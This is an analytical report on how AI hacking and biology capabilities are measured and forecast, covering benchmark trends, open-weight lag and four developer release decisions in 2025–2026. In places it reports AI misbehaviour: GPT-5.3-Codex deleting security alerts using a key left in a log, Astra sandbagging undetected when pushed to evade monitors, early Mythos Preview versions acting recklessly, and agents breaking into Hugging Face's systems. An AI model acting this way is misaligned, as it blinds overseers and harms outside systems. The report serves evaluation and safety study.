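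The similarity makes it less likely that AISI's trend is a quirk of its tasks. It also fits AISI's view that hacking ability is a by-product of broader progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If hacking had improved because developers trained specifically for it, there would be little reason to expect software skills to improve at nearly the same speed.

But the two series aren't fully independent. METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, and the two organisations test many of the same models. Both prefer self-contained tasks with a clear measure of success, and both lack human completion times for many of their longest tasks. These shared methods could exaggerate progress in both series.

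METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but the horizons differ greatly between fields, so nobody can infer from a model's software horizon how long a hacking task it can do.

A doubling time doesn't show which ability comes first, and this is its most important limit for early warning. Coding would be a leading indicator of hacking if models reached a given level in coding and then, after a fairly steady delay, a corresponding level in hacking. If the two improve together at the same speed, tests of them measure the same progress, and watching one gives no extra notice of the other. The similar doubling times therefore support using software tests as a check on hacking tests, but not as an earlier alarm.

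The software trend may still be a better guide to hacking than to some other dangers. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's November results, reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success, has driven progress in coding and maths because computers can check the answers. Much of hacking can be checked this way too, since an exploit either works or doesn't. Choices about new directions for AI research are harder to check, so a developer watching for AI that speeds up AI research has less reason to trust the software trend.

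### How far open-weight models lag behind

Even with a perfect forecast of the leading models, defenders wouldn't know when anyone will be able to use the same abilities without safeguards. Companies that keep their models closed can monitor users, ban accounts, improve their filters or withdraw a model. Once a company publishes a model's weights (its parameters), users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

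AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the delay by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 AISI put the delay at 4 to 7 months, shorter than the 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The newer range comes from GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. On AISI's isolated hacking tasks, it matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the isolated tasks after five months, but did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't a leader in hacking even when it was new. Open-weight models seem to catch up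 sooner on isolated skills than on complete attacks, though AISI considers the evidence from cyber ranges weaker because it has few of them.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI calculated that a full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If V4-Pro could succeed even occasionally, the number of months it is behind would understate the danger. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

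The next test was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it did not run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models did so in 20 on average. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest US models.

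Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The delay was therefore about three months if counted to the first success. But no open-weight model had yet matched Mythos Preview's exploits, so by that measure the delay had not ended. The length of the delay depends on whether the danger is an attack that works occasionally or one that works reliably.

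Epoch AI found a longer delay in October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's hacking index to show that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's 4 to 7 months, since the two ranges overlap and come from different models and tests.

Moonshot then announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said that it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it did about as well as Anthropic's model from June on three new ranges with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held, while the hacking ability of openly available models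 had risen.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the new ranges, Doing Life, as a small company network with real-time antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods switched off. *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. Neither model finished the hardest range, Zero Energy. These results include too few attempts to show which model is better, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time would get three or more successes in ten attempts about a third of the time. The models differed more clearly in their safeguards, since AISI had to test Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, and Kimi refused nothing. A successful run cost about $42.

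Mythos 5 came out in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, with its weights released in November, so the delay was four to five months. This may be an underestimate, because Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, from April. If Mythos Preview could have done about as well on the new ranges, the real delay was six to seven months, similar to Epoch AI's figure.

For organisations that have to protect themselves, this delay is probably the most usable warning that capability tests now provide. When a closed model shows an ability, they can assume that a version without safeguards will follow in about four to ten months, without having to predict the next jump or decide which score counts as dangerous. An organisation that did this when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have expected a comparable open-weight model between August 2026 and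 February 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights arrived in November, within that window.

However, a six-month window is wide, and the prediction has succeeded only once. The delay also depends on a few companies, which could stop publishing weights or publish them sooner. Tracking the delay gives no warning of harm from the closed models themselves. The countdown also has to start with the closed model, because tests of the open one may come too late. AISI published its comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on 8 December, after Kimi's weights were already available to download.

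## How well people forecast the scores and the risk levels

Human forecasts might give better warning than trend lines, which only extend past scores, because people can also allow for a new training method or a company's plans. The fullest check on this is a survey in which AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people around the end of 2024 what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025.

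### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) ran the survey reported in *AI 2025 Forecasts* from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. They promoted it on Twitter, on a mailing list and through their own networks, and 421 people took part, though not everyone answered every question.

The respondents weren't typical of the public, or even of AI researchers. In Epoch AI's analysis of the results, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, most of them five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. One might expect such a group to forecast scores that were too high.

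| Test | Starting score in the survey | Median forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but luck helped with both. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. That already exceeded the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave forecasts that were somewhat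 too high. The accurate overall median of 40% combines the earlier forecasts, which were too low, with these later ones.

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, seven points too high. Some respondents had argued that companies trained their models specifically to do well on it. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, because other analyses had found faults in only 5–10% of them. But OpenAI later audited the questions and found faults in about 16%, which would make 88% hard to reach legitimately.

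### Why the Cybench forecasts were too low

Among the tests scored by percentage, the forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking test. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82%, solving 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic had set up, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. The median forecast was about eight tasks too low.

Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave and suggests two main reasons why forecasts were too low. Some people said the test seemed hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might bring them more scrutiny. Someone with this view could have expected models to reach 80% in private and still have forecast a published score of 60%. The survey therefore doesn't show how far respondents underestimated the models' actual hacking ability.

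The organisers also gave respondents an outdated starting point. They listed the best Cybench score as 35%, unaware that US government testers had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding the same gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For Cybench, 70% of the 130 ranges contained the actual score of 82%. That was the lowest share for any of the five tests, and the highest was 87%, for SWE-bench Verified. These respondents were somewhat overconfident about hacking, but most of them had considered the actual score plausible.

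### Forecasts from fitted curves

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted some of the same scores with a formula. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The ratings work like those in chess. The forecast has two steps:

rating = c × release date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

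The first line describes how the leading models' ratings rise over time. The second uses σ, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to turn a rating into a test score. Pimpale and colleagues estimated c and d from the leading models only, and e and f from all the models they had. When they tried the method on past data from 38 models, its typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points. Some of those trials covered only about two months, so they provide little evidence about how accurate forecasts are a year ahead.

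The method gave two forecasts for January 2026 on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. The low forecast was based on a simple scaffold, and the high one included the best published results. The forecasts were 55% and 66% on Cybench, and 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The high forecasts were close to the survey's medians of 62% and 88%, and were wrong in the same direction as the median on each benchmark.

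Weak elicitation probably explains part of the Cybench error. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues thought far less effort had gone into getting good results on Cybench, so even their high forecast rested on scores that understated what models could do. They also warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because nearly all their data came from models built before companies began training models to reason at length. Their RE-Bench forecast did prove too conservative. It predicted a score of 0.73 for January 2026 and 1 around December 2026, but the best model had already reached 1.13 by the end of 2025.

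It did better on one date. The high forecast had SWE-bench Verified reaching 90% around March 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, came closest on Cybench with a simpler method, fitting an S-shaped curve directly to past Cybench scores and predicting 80% for December 2025. This forecast had advantages, since Dean published it in April 2025, allowed the model ten submissions per task and included models that companies hadn't released. Still, it supports Epoch AI's view that extending the trend would have helped. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its staff, who are colleagues of Dean's, also did particularly well on Cybench compared with other respondents.

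### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it gave its models. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before taking safeguards into account. The median forecasts were a 60% chance that cybersecurity would go from low to medium, a 65% chance that model autonomy would do the same, and a 30% chance that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high. The survey's organisers judged that all three rises happened. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be settled because OpenAI stopped tracking that risk in April 2025.

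The outcomes alone are weak evidence that respondents underestimated the risks. If the three percentages were right and the events were independent, all three would happen about 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.65 × 0.3). The chance would be higher if general progress in AI tends to raise all three levels.

In their explanations, many respondents argued that models would struggle to help experts develop truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the high level by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Respondents didn't expect that either, yet Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5.2 seems to have done so.

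A risk level is a company's decision under rules the company writes, so predicting one is different from predicting harm. A forecaster has to guess what the company's models will be able to do, how cautious the company will be, and whether it will change the rules. When OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the biological question "ambiguous" because the new version tracked that risk differently, but it was counted as a yes in the final results. A company can also raise a rating before anyone has shown that the ability exists, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

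Harm depends on attackers and defenders as well as on AI ability, and forecasts of it are much harder to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate predictions, gave 70%. Nobody can check these forecasts until then unless such an event happens sooner.

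### Biology forecasts that missed in both directions

The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI gained various abilities. They also predicted when AI would gain those abilities.

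Respondents predicted when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in laboratory experiments. The median respondent said after 2030, according to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute then worked with SecureBio, which had helped create the test, and found that o3 already matched a top team in April 2025, so the forecast was more than five years too late. The median expert thought this ability would raise the yearly risk of such an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%.

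The forecasters' main mistake was probably underestimating what models could already do. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* shows that, before o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro from February 2024 had beaten the median expert, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done better than about three-quarters of the experts. Someone who knew those scores would have had little reason to expect a wait until after 2030. In this case, publishing test results earlier could have given a better warning than asking experts to predict them.

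By contrast, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help with practical laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, while superforecasters expected 16%. Respondents also overestimated the success rate without AI, though by less, predicting 12% when the result was 6.6%. They expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference.

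### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest ran another survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January and covered test scores, uplift, company revenues and public opinion. Its questions run to the end of the year, so the organisers can't score it yet. Some other forecasts for 2026 have already proved too low, although they concern software.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 problems, so a few lucky successes could have made a large difference.

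The panel next underestimated the growth of METR's time horizons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. By November, GPT-6 Astra could reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, even an 80% horizon one-sixth as long, about 6.7 hours, would be nearly twice the panel's forecast.

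Even a forecaster with a strong record can underestimate AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey and had been too optimistic about nearly every test. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) says that the median already looked too low by early March. By August, Cotra judged that AI was reaching a broader set of milestones 30–50% faster than predicted, with maths well ahead and tasks such as organising events roughly on schedule.

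For hacking, the closest comparison is AISI's estimate of the doubling time. AISI shortened it from 8 months to 4.7 months, and then two new models also exceeded the faster trend.

### How much the errors have in common

Four forecasts about hacking or biology were clearly off. Those for the Cybench score, OpenAI's biological risk level and the virology test were too low, and the one for the laboratory trial was too high. This is weak evidence of a consistent bias, because if forecasters were equally likely to be wrong in either direction, at least three of four independent errors would be in the same direction 62.5% of the time. The errors also aren't independent, since two came from the same survey and all four concern models from about the same period.

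People also underestimated AI in areas that have little to do with danger. AI Digest's respondents forecast an OSWorld score that was 12.6 points too low, and they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion when the real figure was $30.4 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute had found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests of maths and general knowledge too. The forecasts for hacking and biology may therefore have been low because fast progress is hard to predict in any area. A smaller group overestimated progress on one test. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* put the same questions to visitors of a forecasting website, and 15 people expected a FrontierMath score of 65.7%, when the actual score was 40.7%.

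For a developer deciding when to have safeguards ready, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. Using the upper end of people's ranges would have helped with Cybench, because at least 70% of the respondents who gave a range put its upper end at 82% or higher. It would have made the forecasts for the laboratory trial even less accurate, so this approach suits predictions of test scores better than predictions of what novices can do with a model's help.

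## Four cases from 2025 and 2026: what was known, and when

Forecasts that are too low matter less if developers' own tests still detect a dangerous model in time. Between May 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards or held a model back because of test results, once over biology and three times over hacking. The dates of these decisions show how much warning there was and who received it.

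### Biology in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. In July, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user, as High in biology. Neither company had shown that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but both acted because they couldn't rule it out.

Earlier tests had given reason to worry. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. But a high score on such a test shows that a model can give expert advice, not that a novice could carry it out.

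OpenAI also warned the public. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company set out plans in June 2025 for stronger safeguards and more outside testing, when its models were approaching the High level in biology. About a month later, it gave ChatGPT agent that rating. The warning came late for expert advice on virology, however, because o3 could already give it.

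Further testing didn't settle whether the models were dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives results from several biology tests that the company was still running in February 2026. Every model in the comparison beat the median expert on virology troubleshooting. On a test of finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures, none of them reached 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs. Whether the models seemed to have overtaken experts therefore depended on the test.

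OpenAI deals with some of this uncertainty by assuming the worst. A model that refuses to answer a biology question gets a lower score even if it could have answered correctly, so OpenAI counts refusals and limited, safe answers as correct when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. In one test, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave such responses 30% of the time. OpenAI also continued to treat its later models as High in biology.

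Both companies acted because they were unsure, so it is hard to say whether their 2025 decisions were correct warnings or false alarms. Evidence about what novices can do with a model's help would be more informative than more exam scores.

### OpenAI's first High rating for hacking

OpenAI gave more notice of its first High rating in cybersecurity. When it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it rated the model below High but expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), which OpenAI published on 10 December, repeated the warning and cited the rise in capture-the-flag scores from 27% to 76%. The company also announced a programme to give vetted defenders better access to its models. It then rated its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High too.

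On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack at scale or avoid detection. It chose one test for each skill and set a "canary" threshold for each test. In OpenAI's view, a model must pass all three to count as High, but passing doesn't prove that it is High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

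Only one of the three scores changed much between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. The newer model did no better on capture-the-flag tasks, the test OpenAI had cited in its December warning. On CVE-Bench, where models attack flawed web applications, the success rate rose from 87% to 90%. The large gain was on OpenAI's own cyber ranges, where the number of scenarios completed rose from 8 to 12 out of 15. The capture-the-flag score had been useful as a general warning, but it had stopped rising by the time a model reached the threshold.

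The small gain on CVE-Bench may have mattered too. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2-Codex had missed the High level because it wasn't consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is its test of consistency. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, or 102 attempts in all, so a gain of three percentage points means about three more successes. If OpenAI judged consistency by this test alone, the rating could have depended on a few attempts.

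The range scores hadn't risen steadily toward the threshold either. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed nine of the 15 scenarios, one more than the newer GPT-5.2-Codex, and one of GPT-5.2-Codex's passes may have come from a mistake in the scenario, which OpenAI later repaired. OpenAI had added four of the scenarios for the February release. On the 11 older ones, those two models completed nine and eight, and the February model completed ten, so anyone who followed only the older scenarios would have seen little sign of a jump.

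Giving models hints provided a better early sign. One of the new scenarios requires a model to find a flaw in a program and exploit it. Earlier models could solve it only when testers supplied some technical details, but GPT-5.3-Codex solved it without help. Tests with hints can therefore show that a model is close to an ability even when it scores zero without them, as van Adrichem and colleagues found for maths. However, OpenAI published this result in February, along with the model that no longer needed the hint.

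GPT-5.3-Codex still had clear weaknesses. It seemed at first to succeed in one of the scenarios that required it to avoid detection. It had set off too many alerts, but it found a key that the testers had left in a log by mistake and used it to delete the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model tried similar tricks and failed the scenario. It also completed none of Irregular's scenarios for whole attacks.

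OpenAI's public statements about the rating differed in certainty. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". In the system card, the company said that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and was applying the rating as a precaution. Someone who read only Altman's post could have thought that OpenAI had confirmed the ability.

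OpenAI released the model with new safeguards. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations for signs of attacks, and tracked suspicious behaviour by each account. Logged-in users still had the advanced abilities by default, but those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity. OpenAI says that preparing the safeguards took months, so it probably began before it had the model's final scores, as early warning is supposed to allow.

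The public had eight weeks between the December warning and the release, or up to three months counting from the November one. The rating may also have served as an early warning, because GPT-5.4, released in March, completed some of Irregular's scenarios. Judged by those scenarios, the rating had looked like a false alarm in February. By the same measure, OpenAI had its safeguards in place about a month before its models began to complete whole attacks.

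### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had come close to completing AISI's range The Last Ones, a sign that complete attacks were coming within reach. Early signs during training also suggested to Anthropic that the model's stronger successor, Claude Mythos Preview, would be very capable in general, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems, the company's first review of this kind. An early version then went into internal use on 24 February.

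Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview showed what the company called "a striking leap" in hacking ability. The model could find zero-day flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Its lead over Opus 4.6 was especially large on ExploitGym, where it succeeded on about ten times as many tasks.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. They could look for flaws and repair them before attackers had a comparable model.

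Test results persuaded Anthropic to hold the model back, although its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this and no threshold set in advance had triggered the decision. This supports testing broadly, because a company that measured only what its policy required might have missed the reason for concern. The restriction also depended on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders, and another company with the same results could have released the model.

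The policy did require Anthropic to judge whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed that threshold. The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI doing the research. The company was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model.

Six weeks passed between the start of internal use and the announcement. Anthropic reports that early versions of the model occasionally took reckless actions during that time, and that internal use revealed problems in the company's safety processes. The tests came early enough to keep the model from the general public, but not before the company's own systems were exposed to it. The 24-hour review was an attempt to reduce that risk.

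AISI tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag tasks and a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack that AISI thinks would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and finished 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps without ever completing the attack.

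AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in development. By May, AISI had found that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The gain on The Last Ones could be chance, because two versions with the same 45% success rate would differ by three or more successes in 10 attempts about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower completions are better evidence of a real improvement.

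The new checkpoint changed AISI's estimate of what the best models could do, although Anthropic had not announced a new model. A planner who relied on the April results would have concluded that Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, which was wrong within weeks. To catch such changes, developers would need to repeat their tests whenever they update a model substantially, and outside testers would need access to the updates.

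Epoch AI later estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, so anyone who planned by the trend would have expected such a model later. Organisations outside Project Glasswing learned of the ability when Anthropic announced it, but most attackers couldn't use the model. The first comparable model that anyone could download, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in November. Defenders therefore had about seven months to prepare for it, the longest notice in any of the four cases. They had most of that time because Anthropic restricted access and other developers needed time to catch up.

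### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had less time with Astra, its first model at the Critical level, the highest in its framework. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, as High. On 6 August, after a few days of internal tests on the unreleased Astra, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out the Critical level, and told the public the next day. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing, and planned tests with government agencies.

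On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release in the meantime. The delay also had another cause. OpenAI had halted some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, an incident that did not involve Astra. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the delay the Critical finding would have caused by itself.

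The evidence for the rating included Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built an internal version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On that version, Astra ran code of its choice on the target far more often than Sol did and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-day flaws during the test and used them in an attack that it could not have copied from a published solution.

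According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on the internal version. Contamination may not explain the whole gap between 39% and 100%, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. The improvement over Sol is large but hard to state exactly, because OpenAI had published two different scores for Sol on its internal test. Astra's score is about seven times the lower one and a little over three times the higher one.

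Experts then tested Astra against a real browser and a real operating system, both with strong defences. Astra found previously unknown flaws in each and combined them into working attacks. In the browser test, it could then run commands on the computer itself. These results are closer to OpenAI's definition of Critical than a benchmark score is, because the definition concerns unknown flaws in well-protected systems. However, the definition requires such attacks on "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge how far it could generalise from a few.

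Irregular was more reserved than OpenAI. It concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not see successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two findings may be compatible, because OpenAI and Irregular may have chosen different targets or used different standards for "hardened". Still, they show that competent testers can disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold, even when they agree that it is dangerous.

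OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating and 27 days after its first public warning. It gave a limited set of organisations access first and planned to open the model to all paying ChatGPT users within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's test of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. Because about one request in 12 still got past the model's refusals, OpenAI added monitoring and account restrictions.

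OpenAI also reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. This could make future warnings less reliable. OpenAI found no general tendency to break rules in this way, and Astra respected safety restrictions better than Sol did.

### The Zero Energy test

Outside evidence for the Critical rating came in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models did on the institute's hardest cyber range, which had taken five months to build. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no route deliberately left for the attacker to find, and its defences are stronger.

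GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, and a technical fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes out of 12 are strong evidence that a model is reliable on this range, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in every run.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The five hours in the title refer to the fastest run. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while one by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models passed every time, so their success rates don't distinguish them, but the time and cost show that the newer one is better.

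The models received only the objective. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. An attacker who can do this doesn't need a published method, so defenders can't rely only on blocking known methods.

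Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards OpenAI uses for the public versions. The network ran automatic protection software, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. One of Windows' main security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onward. The company network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

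AISI misconfigured the network, which gave the models another advantage. They were supposed to break in through the outward-facing machines, but they could reach protected internal services without doing so. They still had no passwords or accounts. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI regards this as equivalent to starting with a foothold in the network. Its older ranges also start with the attacker already inside, so the mistake doesn't make Zero Energy easier than those in this respect. But AISI lost the chance to test the break-in itself. It plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version.

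The lack of defenders is a more serious limit, because other tests suggest that models have improved least at avoiding detection. On Irregular's isolated tasks for this skill, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 49%, and the later models Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 51% and 52%. Over the same period, scores for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 80% to 100%. An alert security team might therefore have stopped some of the attacks on Zero Energy, though the test can't show how many.

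AISI nevertheless concluded that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, because the models met one of OpenAI's two conditions: they devised and carried out a complete new attack on a hardened target, given a high-level goal. That conclusion is reasonable if "hardened" describes how well a network is set up, but weaker if it also implies that people are defending the network.

Sol's failures suggest that models gained this ability between Sol (July) and GPT-6 Astra (September), although AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. AISI published these results on 1 December, 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's release. They helped to confirm OpenAI's decision but came too late to influence it.

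AISI was earlier with GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested a version of the model from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the system card on 17 November. OpenAI then released the model with tighter limits on the riskier kinds of hacking help. Outsiders still had to wait another two weeks for AISI's results. When they appeared, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their risks.

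### How much notice the decisions gave

In all four cases, the developer acted before the general public could use the model. The tests were therefore useful even when OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't say exactly what their models could do, because the results gave the companies a reason to add safeguards or limit access while this could still prevent misuse.

The tests rarely gave warning that an ability was about to appear inside the company. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced what it could do. OpenAI had to pause work already under way with Astra. Anyone who stole either model during those weeks would have gained its abilities before the public had any warning, and the model itself could also have caused harm before then.

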